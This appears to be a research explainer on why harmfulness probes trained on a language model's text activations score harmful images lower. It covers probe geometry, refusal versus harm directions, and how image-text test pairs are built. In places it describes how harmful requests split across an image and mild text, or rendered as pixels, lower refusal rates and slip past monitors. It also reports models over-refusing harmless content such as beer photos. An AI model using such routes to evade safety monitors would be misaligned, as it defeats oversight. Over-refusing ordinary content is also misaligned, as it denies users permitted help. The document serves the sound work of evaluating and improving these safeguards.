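# Confounds in measuring probe transfer between harmful images and equivalent text

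## What probe transfer is and how a score can fall

A harmfulness probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state and estimates whether the input is harmful. Probes add little computation, because the model already computes that internal state and the probe needs little more than one multiplication. Google already uses probes in its public products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect when users ask Gemini models for help with cyberattacks, and reports that probes are fragile when inputs stop resembling the training data.

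Images are very different from the text used to train a text probe. A team with a working text probe will still want to try it on images to avoid collecting and labeling a second dataset. Harmful images then often score lower than supposedly equivalent text. For example, *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports a fall in accuracy from about 90% to about 60%. One possible explanation is that the model fails to recognize harm in images, but there are others, including faults in the test.

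### From an image to an activation

A language model works on tokens, which for text are words or fragments of words. It looks up each token in a fixed table to get a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. A picture has no entry in that table, so the most common design for a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) adds two parts. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) calls them a vision encoder and a bridge module. The encoder turns the picture into vectors, and the bridge, also known as a projector, converts those into vectors of the kind the language model takes.

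*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 passes an image to its language model. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, giving a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each with its own vector. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 by 16, or 256 vectors, and a linear projection maps these into the language model. In Qwen2.5-VL, a similar model, the projected vectors sit in the context like any other token's vector, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

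Some models depart from this outline. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that merges each 2-by-2 block of visual features into one token and adds further image features at the first three layers of the language model, so visual information also enters after the input stage. The 12-billion-parameter model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has no vision encoder and projects raw pixel patches directly into the space of token vectors. None of these designs guarantees that the projected vectors fall in the same region as word vectors.

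Each layer of the model updates the vector at every token position. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation, or h. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers, so a 300-token prompt produces 8,400 activations of 3,584 numbers each, and anyone building a probe needs a rule for choosing among them. Many probes use the last token of the prompt, because its activation can carry information from everything before it, including an image. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), a study of text probes across languages, adds that the model has processed the whole request by then but has not begun to answer, so the probe picks up the processing of the input rather than the coming reply. Averaging over tokens is also common. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averages over the last eight tokens, and the simplest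 Gemini probe averages over all of them.

### From an activation to a score

A linear probe turns the activation into a single number:

s = w·h + b

Here w is a vector with one weight for each coordinate of h, the dot multiplies w and h coordinate by coordinate and adds the results, and b is a constant. A higher s means a more harmful input. As Tsatsos points out, only movement along w changes s, so an activation can move any distance at right angles to w without changing its score.

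*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the two usual ways of finding w. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability of harm, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b to fit those probabilities to the training labels, with a penalty on large weights. A score of zero corresponds to a probability of one half, so zero is the natural threshold. Researchers usually first rescale each coordinate to mean zero and unit variance over the training texts. They must apply the same rescaling to images, because recomputing it on the images would subtract the average image activation and remove part of the shift under study.

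The other method needs no optimisation. It averages the activations of the harmful texts, averages those of the benign texts, and takes the difference:

w = μ(harmful) − μ(benign)

If the texts come in pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the two texts in each pair share. A threshold midway between the two means gives a simple classifier that labels an input harmful when its activation is nearer the harmful mean. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) score whether a case complies with a written rule, and they get a usable direction from ten labelled pairs.

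The two methods often find different directions w. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains the difference with a distinction from neuroimaging. A probe's weights form a filter, the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, while the difference of means is a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. A filter may put weight on a coordinate only because that cancels noise elsewhere. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared filters and patterns for 150 probes, which separated recovering from failed states on 25 tasks and had nothing to do with harm. The patterns were almost identical to the difference of means. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means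 a right angle. So an image could shift activations along one of these vectors and at right angles to the other. The same images in the same model would then show a large drop in score with one probe and none with the other.

### Transfer, accuracy and AUROC

Transfer is how well a probe fitted on text classifies or ranks image inputs without refitting. It can also be measured between languages. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* fits its probes only on English prompts and uses them to score every other language, so every non-English result measures transfer.

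Two measures of probe transfer are common. Accuracy at the text threshold is the share of images the probe classifies correctly using a threshold chosen on text. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random benign one. It ranges from 0 to 1, with chance at 0.5, and does not depend on a threshold.

Subtracting the same amount from every image score doesn't change the order of the images, so AUROC stays the same, but accuracy at the old threshold can fall sharply. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes equal numbers of harmful and benign inputs, a threshold of zero, and normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 around each mean.

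| Case | Mean harmful score | Mean benign score | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 | −2 | 98% | 0.998 |
| Images, every score 1.5 lower | 0.5 | −3.5 | 85% | 0.998 |
| Images, every score 3 lower | −1 | −5 | 58% | 0.998 |
| Images, classes closer together | 0.5 | −0.5 | 69% | 0.76 |

The probe has lower accuracy on the images whose scores all fell by 3 than on the images whose classes moved closer together, but a much higher AUROC. The AUROC correctly reflects how much accuracy a new threshold can recover. Moving the threshold from 0 to −3 restores the 98% accuracy on the first set, while no threshold gets the second set (the bottom row) above 69%.

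Real probes show both patterns, even when every input is text. When Sadhu and colleagues moved their probe between 20 regulatory domains, average AUROC barely changed, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. Average accuracy at a fixed threshold also fell only slightly, from 0.903 to 0.880, but in the worst cases it fell to 0.556, which is close to guessing. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), the probes' AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the original test to between 0.701 and 0.860 on closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. Choosing a new threshold on matched examples still left an error of 23% to 33%. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) calls the first pattern an operating-point failure, where the ordering is good but the harmful inputs fall below the threshold, and the second a ranking failure, where the ordering itself is poor.

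A fixed threshold can also miss more harmful inputs at the same time as AUROC falls. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one text dataset. In another text dataset, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts, and AUROC was also lower, at 0.67 to 0.84. A comparison between harmful text from one benchmark and harmful images from another is therefore likely to show some drop from the change of dataset alone.

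### Six explanations of a low image score

Suppose, then, that harmful images score lower than their matching texts. At least six things could be going on.

1. Image activations sit further down along w. If a picture moves the activation from h to h + δ, the score changes by w·δ. For example, attaching any photograph at all, of a kitten or of a corpse, takes two points off.
2. The harmful and benign classes sit closer together. A photograph of a beating still outscores a photograph of a handshake, but by one point, where sentences describing the two scenes differ by four.
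3. The model encodes the harm along another direction. A new probe fitted on photographs separates beatings from handshakes easily, while the text probe gives both the same score.
4. The image shows less harm than the text states. The text says that a man stabs his neighbour to death, and the picture has a man on a doorstep holding a knife.
5. The model did not recognise what the image shows. The photograph is of a pipe bomb, and the model takes it for a piece of plumbing.
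6. The picture and the text are different requests. The text asks how to stab someone and get away with it. The picture is of a knife, and a photograph of a knife asks for nothing.

Displacement, narrowing and a change of direction are changes in the geometry of the activations. The doorstep picture and the missing request are problems with the test material, and a probe that gives them low scores may be working correctly. When the model mistakes a bomb for plumbing, the failure is in perception and occurs before the probe is applied.

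The average score of the harmful images is not enough to distinguish these explanations. In the table above, it is 0.5 both when every image loses 1.5 points and when the classes move together. A set of half-explicit pictures could also produce 0.5 with no fault in the model or the probe. More than one explanation can apply at once, and a carelessly built test could easily contain four of them.

Published work gives some support to each of the geometric explanations, though mostly for refusal rather than harmfulness. In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) took harmful text requests and computed the direction from those a model complied with to those it refused. Images and audio broadly followed the same direction, which counts against the model using a separate direction for images. Image-only inputs moved furthest from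 text, and the further inputs moved, the more the refused and complied groups overlapped. This overlap is evidence of narrowing, but not direct evidence of displacement along the probe, because Guo and colleagues had first removed the part of the movement along the refusal direction.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, found evidence against a shared direction. In their analysis, about five directions capture the safety signal for text, while the visual signal needs at least 50. The two studies' results may be compatible, since images could share one direction with text and still carry most of their signal in others. But both studies fitted their directions to what models refused, and a direction that separates harmful from benign inputs may not behave the same way.

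There is clearer evidence that the request matters. Li and colleagues showed ten models harmful images alongside different questions. With an unrelated harmless question, nine of the ten refused less than 26% of the time. With a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the picture, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% across models. Refusal is not a probe score, but if the accompanying text changes behaviour this much, an image alone is a poor match for a written request. In the extreme case, neither the image nor the text is harmful alone. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) crosses harmful and benign images with harmful and benign prompts, and its aligned model refuses only when the image and the prompt are both harmful. For material like that, there is no good way to rate the harmfulness of the image by itself.

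### Why the cause matters

Each cause needs a different fix. If images only sit lower along w, measuring the shift on images and moving the threshold is enough, and the probe can stay the same. If the classes have moved closer together or the harm lies along another direction, a new threshold does little, and the probe needs labelled images in its training data. If the images show the harm only weakly or leave out the request in the text, the test needs to be improved. If the model does not recognise what is in the image, changing the probe will not help, but a higher image resolution might. Gemma 4, for instance, allows the maximum number of tokens per image to be set from 70 to 1,120, and at the low end the model has much less detail for recognising a small weapon in the corner of a photograph.

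Lowering the probe's threshold to make up for pictures that show little harm produces false alarms on harmless ones. Refitting the probe on the same pictures is worse, because it trains the probe on wrong labels, such as a picture of a man on a doorstep labeled as a murder.

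## Checking what the text-trained probe responds to

A probe can do well on text for reasons that have little to do with harm. In most datasets, the harmful requests contain words like "bomb" and "steal" and the harmless ones mostly don't, so a probe that has learned to detect these words classifies nearly every request correctly. A photograph has no words, so such a probe will give it a low score whatever it shows, and that score is not evidence of how the model handles images.

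Suppose a probe adds 3 points for alarming words and 1 point for harm itself, and the model encodes harm in pictures exactly as it does in text. Harmful texts average 4 and benign texts 0. Harmful pictures, which contain no alarming words, average 1 and benign pictures 0. The gap between the classes falls from 4 to 1, which looks like narrowing, so a researcher who trusted the probe would look for a fault in the model that isn't there.

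### Words, phrasing and harm

Probes can pick up surface cues. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones with over 98% accuracy. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, mostly scored above 95% on the same kind of data. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the grammar, for example by changing a request about making a bomb to one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these requests as malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless requests, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. This suggests that the probes had partly learned how harmful requests are phrased, and a photograph contains neither that phrasing nor the words.

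A fairer test uses prompts whose vocabulary doesn't reveal whether they are harmful. XSTest has 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same words, such as a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. OR-Bench includes 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but passed the benchmark's moderation, and 655 that were flagged as toxic.

Tsatsos used both in October 2026 to study whether a probe still works after a change of model. He trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to successors, including reasoning models distilled from each base (fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model). The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.027. His comparison with classifiers given only the prompt text matters more for anyone planning to use a probe on images.

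On XSTest, the best text-only classifier used sequences of three to five characters and reached an AUROC of 0.728. A classifier using single words reached 0.679, and one using prompt length reached 0.508, which is about chance. The probes on the base models reached 0.878 to 0.931. Tsatsos always tested on a type of prompt missing from the training data, and held out its safe and unsafe versions together, so a probe couldn't succeed by remembering which words went with which label. The probes therefore do more than count words or word fragments, but they could still have learned some other habit of the people who wrote XSTest.

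The probes never trained on OR-Bench, so it can test whether their lead over the text-only classifier comes from quirks of XSTest. On OR-Bench, the text-only classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. The probe on Qwen2.5-32B had the largest lead, 0.20, which is hard to attribute to quirks of XSTest. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B had the smallest, 0.03, which is within the uncertainty, so on these prompts that probe may add no information beyond the text.

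At the default threshold of zero, the base probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they don't flag everything. But they also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. Some of those may be labelling errors, since the labels come from moderation rather than an independent judgment of harm. Still, rates this high suggest that the probes respond partly to how alarming a prompt sounds. On images, such a probe could score a photo of bloody surgery as more harmful than a photo of neatly arranged bomb components.

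### Three contrasts under one name

Even a probe that ignores surface wording may be tracking the model's refusals. Published work uses names like "safety direction" and "refusal direction" for at least three different contrasts:

- Harmful against benign. The labels come from the dataset, and the model's reply plays no part.
- Refused against accepted. The labels come from what the model did, whether or not the input was harmful.
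- Refused against complied, within harmful inputs. Every input is harmful, so the labels differ only in the model's response.

Papers use the name "refusal direction" for directions computed from different contrasts. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes its refusal direction from 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, while the one that Guo and colleagues followed from text to images compares harmful requests that were refused with harmful requests that were complied with.

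Suppose a model receives a photograph of a pipe bomb with a request for building instructions. It recognises the bomb and answers anyway, though it refuses the same request in text. To work out how this input scores under each contrast, we can give every activation two made-up coordinates, harm and refusal, each 0 or 1. Suppose the training data has 100 harmful inputs, of which the model refuses 60, and 100 benign inputs, of which it refuses 20. The differences of means then give the directions below, and the scores are dot products with them.

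| Contrast | Direction (harm, refusal) | Bomb request in text, refused | Bomb picture, answered | Harmless picture, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful − benign | (1, 0.4) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Refused − accepted | (0.42, 1) | 1.42 | 0.42 | 1.0 |
| Refused − complied, harmful inputs only | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

In this example, the bomb picture is as harmful as the text, and the model encodes its harm in the same way. Its score still falls by 29%, 71% or 100%, depending on the contrast, because the model answered rather than refused. With the two contrasts built on refusals, a harmless picture even scores higher than the bomb. The direction from the contrast between harmful and benign inputs also partly reflects refusal, because the model refuses harmful inputs more often.

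### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

The example assumes that models represent harm and refusal separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found something close to that in three chat models. They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the fixed tokens that the chat template adds before the reply. Harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused help distinguish harmfulness from refusal. Activations for these requests mostly grouped with those for requests of the same harmfulness at the end of the instruction, but with those for requests that got the same response at the end of the template. The harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2, though they could differ partly because they were taken at different tokens.

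Zhao and colleagues also tried steering, or adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. They took harmless requests and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction shifted answers towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". If the two directions had been the same, both should have shifted the answers the same way.

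Later work supports the geometric result better than the steering result. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured a cosine of 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, and *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found no cosine above 0.10 at any layer of a multilingual model. But when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the steering test, steering along the harm direction flipped 33% of replies in a Qwen model and none in a controlled run on a Llama model.

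Reading the probe at the end of the instruction reduces interference from refusal but doesn't help with other confounds. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 15 models on reworded prompts and looked at cases where one model refused and another answered. Scores from the end of the instruction came close to revealing nothing about which model had refused, as expected of a score that depends only on the prompt. Scores from the end of the template followed each model's own refusals. At the end of the instruction, however, a word-count classifier ranked harm better than the detector of Zhao and colleagues in every model. Ordinary linear probes did only about as well there as a classifier trained on sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate text model.

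Fitting the probe to refusals would not remove the influence of alarming words either, because refusals also depend on them. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added one irrelevant alarming word to prompts that eight models had answered, and refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points.

Refusal is also more complicated than the single coordinate in the table. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions that share a large component. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), benign prompts that the model refused overlapped with prompts it answered along a direction fitted to harmful refusals. A real harmless picture that the model refuses might therefore score much lower than the 1.0 in the table.

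### Refusals for want of evidence

A model may also refuse a question about an image because it can't tell the answer from the picture, which has nothing to do with danger. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three vision-language models 900 harmless questions about 176 images that don't contain the answers. For example, some questions rested on a false premise, and others described their object too vaguely. A language model then sorted the replies by the reason they gave.

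With no added instructions, the models refused 13.9%, 26.6% and 34.7% of the questions. None of the refusals cited safety. Most cited the missing evidence, and the rest gave no clear reason.

Suresh and colleagues also computed a direction from refused and answered questions of this kind. Adding it to the activations raised refusal by 1 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model and the instructions, and most of the comparisons were statistically clear. So entirely harmless material is enough to build a working refusal direction for images.

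This makes "refused" a risky label for comparing text with images. A model might refuse a written request about a weapon because it is dangerous, and refuse a question about a dark, blurry photograph of the same weapon because it can't make out the object. Anyone who fits or tests a probe on image refusals should first sort them by reason and keep only those that concern safety. The sorting also has to handle replies that both refuse and answer, which made up as much as 9% of the unmodified models' replies under some instructions.

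### Four checks on text

Four checks, all on text, show whether a probe is fit to use on images. The first compares the probe with a words-only baseline trained on the same examples, with the same split between training and test data. The baseline should include character sequences, which beat whole words in the XSTest comparison. A sentence-embedding classifier is a stricter baseline and takes little more effort. If either one matches the probe on text, the probe's low score on images may reflect only the missing text.

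The next test is to score benign prompts that contain alarming words, using the threshold intended for images. Ordinary benign prompts are too easy a test. The simple averaged probe that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini flagged 1.05% of ordinary short prompts but 11.41% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), most probes flagged harmless talk about strategy in a game.

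One benchmark isn't enough to show what the probe responds to. The main probes in *The Entanglement Wall* raised few false alarms on XSTest but flagged 69% to 99% of harmless requests closely matched in topic to harmful ones. Training on matched pairs enabled probes to tell the two apart in the three models tested, so a probe that fails this check may be worth retraining.

Harmful prompts in mild words are the closest text comes to the situation with a photograph, because the harm remains and the alarming vocabulary is gone. Filtering an existing dataset may not produce them. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) removed every example containing any of the 50 most predictive words from a jailbreak test set, and no jailbreaks were left. It is safer to rewrite the requests and have people confirm that they still ask for the same harmful thing. Expect losses: the detector of Zhao and colleagues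 caught only 42% to 75% of harmful requests that had got past the model through persuasive rewriting. If mild wording alone costs a probe several points, a picture could lose the same points without any difference in how the model represents images. (Changing the wording while the image stays fixed is a separate test, of explicitness.)

The last check is to run the probe on a second text dataset without refitting it or changing its threshold. Wang and colleagues found that probes with nearly perfect accuracy on their own data caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections. Even when the probe still works on the second dataset, the size of its drop in performance is worth recording as a baseline for judging the drop on images. For the four base probes that Tsatsos tested, AUROC fell by between 0.09 and 0.24 from XSTest to OR-Bench, both of which are text datasets.

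## Building image and text pairs with the same meaning

Once a probe has passed its checks on text, researchers need images for it to score and a text to compare with each image. They make these pairs in four main ways. The table applies each method to the request "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's door?"

| Construction | The pair | What it keeps | What it can lose or add |
|---|---|---|---|
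| Captioning | A photograph of a man crouching at a lock, and a model's description of it | The depicted scene | Details that the caption omits or invents |
| Generation | The request, and a picture that an image model draws from it | The topic | The asking, and anything that can't be drawn |
| Rendering | The request, and an image of its words | Every word | Any depiction of the scene |
| Splitting | The request, and "How do I do what the image shows?" with an image supplying the rest | The whole request, once the model combines the two parts | The openness of the wording |

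### Captioning a real image

In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) used 20,531 images from two datasets of toxic material. HOD supplied 10,631 pictures of alcohol, cigarettes, guns, knives and insulting gestures, and ToViLaG supplied 9,900 bloody or pornographic ones. They captioned each picture with LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model, and treated the picture and its caption as the same content in two forms. They then told three models to describe the toxic content and measured how often each refused to produce a toxic reply, using another language model to judge the replies.

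LLaVA-1.6 refused 51.94% of the gun captions and 1.95% of the gun photographs. For alcohol, Qwen-VL-Chat refused 83.25% of the captions and 5.48% of the photographs. These models are old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but later studies still build pairs from captions.

A photograph of a beer and its caption may well have the same meaning, but neither is a "toxic input" in any ordinary sense. Xu and colleagues' example for alcohol is a young man sipping beer in what looks like a bar, and their example for cigarettes is a hand holding a lit one. A model should describe these scenes rather than refuse. LLaVA-1.6 refused for 32.03% of the alcohol captions and 0.25% of the alcohol photographs, which may reflect oversensitivity to text more than a failure to recognize harm in images. It also refused more often for alcohol captions than for captions of bloody scenes (11.72%), which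 is hard to explain if its refusals depended on how harmful the content was.

A harmfulness probe that gave low scores to both the picture of beer and its caption would be working correctly. Pictures of guns and knives are less clear, since a revolver lying on a table is dangerous only in some contexts. To estimate the best achievable result, Xu and colleagues also trained an image classifier on toxic and normal pictures, and it blocked only 40.22% of the toxic ones. The classifier may have been weak, but we would also expect this result if many of the pictures don't look toxic.

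Captions can add harm as well as omit it. In one of the case studies, three models described a photograph of a person with a knife. Two mentioned a person holding a knife, while Qwen-VL-Chat described a man who "appears to stab someone". If Qwen-VL-Chat had written the captions, this photograph would have been paired with a description of an assault. The opposite error is likely when a harmful object is easy to overlook or the model can't make sense of the picture, both of which Xu and colleagues list among their main failure cases. The caption then omits the harm, which makes the measured gap too small.

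Zou and colleagues improved on plain captioning by comparing a request plus an image with the same request plus a caption, so the two versions no longer differ in whether they contain a request. But the model that wrote the caption also saw the request and was told to describe the image based on it. This helps the model include the relevant details, but it may also lead the model to read into the image what the request implies. For a photograph of a grey metal tube, the model may well write "a pipe bomb" if the request is about making one, but would probably write "a pipe" if the request is about plumbing.

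The risk was smaller in this study than it could have been, because the harmful requests came from MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark that puts the harmful content in the image and keeps the wording of the question mild. With openly harmful questions, it would be worth captioning every image twice, with and without the request, and scoring both captions with the text probe. If the caption written with the request scores higher, some of the gap between text and image may be harm that came from the request. (It may also be detail that the plain caption missed, so someone has to look at the pictures.)

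Even an accurate caption makes the text version easier, because it names an object that the model has to recognise in the photograph. A gap in probe performance between photographs and accurate captions therefore includes any failure of perception as well as any effect the image has on the geometry of the activations.

### Generating an image from text

Generating images from text can use any existing set of harmful prompts, but a harmful prompt is usually a request, and image models draw scenes. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built a comparison set by feeding the instructions of AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, into the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. One such request is to develop a script that spreads malware. A generator might produce a hooded figure at a keyboard or a screen full of green text, and neither image would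 convey the request for a script.

The generator may also leave out the harm, soften it or draw something else, and you can only find this out by inspecting the pictures. Requests for physical objects and acts lose less meaning as pictures than requests for text, code or advice, so the loss depends on the mix of topics. The same model will show a larger gap between images and text on a test set heavy in fraud and malware than on one heavy in weapons.

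A researcher can avoid some of this mismatch by first writing a description of a scene, generating the picture from it, and using the description rather than the original request as the text half of the pair. Any request can then be added to both halves in identical words. The picture can still depict the scene incorrectly, but it no longer has to express the request.

### Rendering the text as pixels

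Wang, Li and colleagues decided against using generated content for their main dataset, AdvBench-Omni. Their rule was to keep the meaning equivalent across versions and change only the modality, the form in which the model receives the request. For images, they printed the request in black on a white background.

They support the rule with an argument from information theory. Let X be the original text, Y the converted version and S the meaning. The mutual information I(X;S) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about S. A good conversion preserves it:

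I(X;S) ≈ I(Y;S)

Turning an input into activations h can't add information about S that the input lacks. This is the data processing inequality:

I(S;h(X)) ≤ I(S;X) and I(S;h(Y)) ≤ I(S;Y)

If an image and a text carry the same information and the model is good at extracting it, their activations should carry about the same information too. According to Wang, Li and colleagues, a picture generated from a text doesn't carry the same information as the text, because drawing it inevitably changes its meaning.

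For legible rendered text, the first step clearly holds, since a reader can recover the exact words from the image. But the model may not be able to use that information. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports that models often give different and worse answers when the same text arrives as an image, a pattern that earlier work had found in mathematics, coding and knowledge questions. It also warns that most tests use synthetic renderings, so quirks of the rendering could be mistaken for failures of perception. Li and colleagues' evaluation set includes standard, handwritten and poster renderings, which can be compared to check whether style matters.

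A more basic limit for a study of harmful images is that rendering tests reading. A model could read perfectly and still fail to recognise a pipe bomb in a photograph. Rendering also brings back the alarming words, so a probe that mostly responds to them could score rendered requests as high as typed ones. Good transfer to rendered text is therefore weak evidence about photographs. Poor transfer is more informative if the model can read the images, because it can't be due to a scene that shows less harm than the text. Researchers can easily check that the model can read them by asking it to transcribe each image and excluding any it gets wrong.

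### Splitting the request

AdvBench-Omni has 11 versions of each request. Some use a single modality (text, image, audio or video), and the others spread the request over two or three. Wang, Li and colleagues put the 520 harmful requests and 500 benign ones through the same process, which gives 11,220 samples.

For the combined versions, GPT-5 divided each request into an instruction and a payload. It turned "How to make a bomb?" into a text question about how to make the thing in the image, paired with an image of the word "bomb". GPT-5 had instructions to make the text half of each harmful request look innocent on its own. The image shows a word rather than a picture of a bomb, so this construction also tests reading.

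Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused more than 90% of harmful requests presented in a single modality, but about 75% of those split across several. MiniCPM-o-2.6 refused about 50% of split requests. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that combining modalities creates a vulnerability that doesn't depend on content.

That conclusion is too strong, because splitting changes more than the modality. It replaces an explicit request with a mild one that refers to the image, and the model has to work out what "the thing in the image" is. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) shows that wording matters even when the image stays the same. It paired each unsafe image with two prompts that had the same underlying intent, one explicit and one mildly worded. In both Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the explicit prompts were clearly separated from the mild ones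 along an axis that tracks refusal.

The split can also go wrong. In one example given to GPT-5, the text asks for a tutorial on creating "the object shown in the image", but the image contains the phrase "make a bomb using household items", which isn't an object. A person can guess the meaning, and a model probably can too, but the sentence no longer matches the one in the text condition.

Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a request across modalities might confuse the model, and suggest testing versions that put the complete request in every modality. They also argue that the effects on refusal inside the model are too consistent across combinations to come from random confusion. That may be right, but milder wording would also produce consistent effects.

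A simpler control would split the request using only text, with "How do I make the thing named on the next line?" followed by "bomb" on its own line. If the probe score falls as far as it does with the image, the splitting is responsible for the drop, and if the score barely changes, the image is responsible.

Splitting also works with real pictures. *TokenSwap* (2026) converts existing text benchmarks by placing natural images within the text, and uses them to compare 42 models. It wasn't designed for harmful requests, but the same approach could replace only the name of a weapon with a photograph and leave the rest of the request unchanged. The model would then have to recognise the object, but the harmful intent would still be explicit in the text.

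### How far the construction changes the result

Zou and colleagues tested the same harmful topics in several forms, which shows how much the choice of form matters. The table gives the percentage of requests to which MiniGPT-4-7B replied without using any of a list of refusal phrases. A higher number means the model complied more often.

| Form of the request | Illegal activity | Malware | Average of 13 topics |
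|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 14.4 | 71.2 | 52.7 |
| Mild question with a generated picture | 30.3 | 17.9 | 48.0 |
| Mild question with an image of words | 72.8 | 82.1 | 72.0 |
| Mild question with both in one image | 89.7 | 65.5 | 72.4 |

On average, the model complied a little less with generated pictures than with text, and far more with images of words. A researcher who used only generated pictures would therefore miss the large weakness found with images of words. For malware, adding a generated picture cut compliance from 71.2% to 17.9%. Malware is hard to draw, so the model may often have declined because the picture didn't make clear what the question was about.

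These results seem to conflict with AdvBench-Omni, where requests printed as an image led to nearly as many refusals as typed text. This is probably because MM-SafetyBench splits the request between an image and a mild text question, while AdvBench-Omni's single-image version contains the whole request. AdvBench-Omni's refusals also fell when the request was split. The models differ too, so this isn't a clean comparison, but "rendered text" is clearly too vague to describe a test. A report should also state whether the image contained the full request and what text accompanied it.

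The table shows refusals, and probe scores may not change by the same amounts. Activations do depend on how each version is constructed, though. Wang, Li and colleagues compared each version's activations in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with those of the original text. Versions in a single modality kept a cosine similarity to the text above 0.85 through most layers. The split versions dipped to about 0.80 in layers 5 to 17 and recovered to about 0.90. The Stable Diffusion pictures were much less similar, falling from about 0.7 to about 0.6 in layers 15 to 27.

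### Testing meaning with hidden states

Wang, Li and colleagues present these similarities as evidence that AdvBench-Omni preserves meaning and that generated pictures don't. They may be right about the pictures, given how they generated them, but the similarities can't establish it. A transfer study tests whether a model represents matching images and texts in the same way, so it can't also use similar representations as proof that they match.

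The information argument is that equivalent inputs should produce similar internal information if the model extracts meaning well from both, but whether it does is the open question. A similarity of 0.6 could mean that the picture and text have different meanings, or that the model represents the same meaning differently for each. Two sets of activations can also carry the same information without being close together. For example, rotating all the image activations by 90 degrees would lose no information but could reduce their similarity to text to zero.

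Cosine similarity is also a poor measure of whether two prompts match in harmfulness. Activations of different prompts often share a large component, which can hide the small part that a harmfulness probe uses. In the following made-up example, each activation has three coordinates: one for what all prompts share, one for harm, and one for modality. The probe uses only the harm coordinate.

| Input | Activation | Cosine with the text | Probe score |
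|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | (10, 2, 0) | 1.00 | 2 |
| Image that has lost all the harm | (10, 0, 0) | 0.98 | 0 |
| Image that has kept all the harm | (10, 2, 7) | 0.82 | 2 |

A rule that accepted pairs above 0.85 would keep the image that lost the harmful meaning and discard the one that preserved it. Filtering a dataset this way would also tend to remove the pairs with the largest modality offset, shrinking the effect under study.

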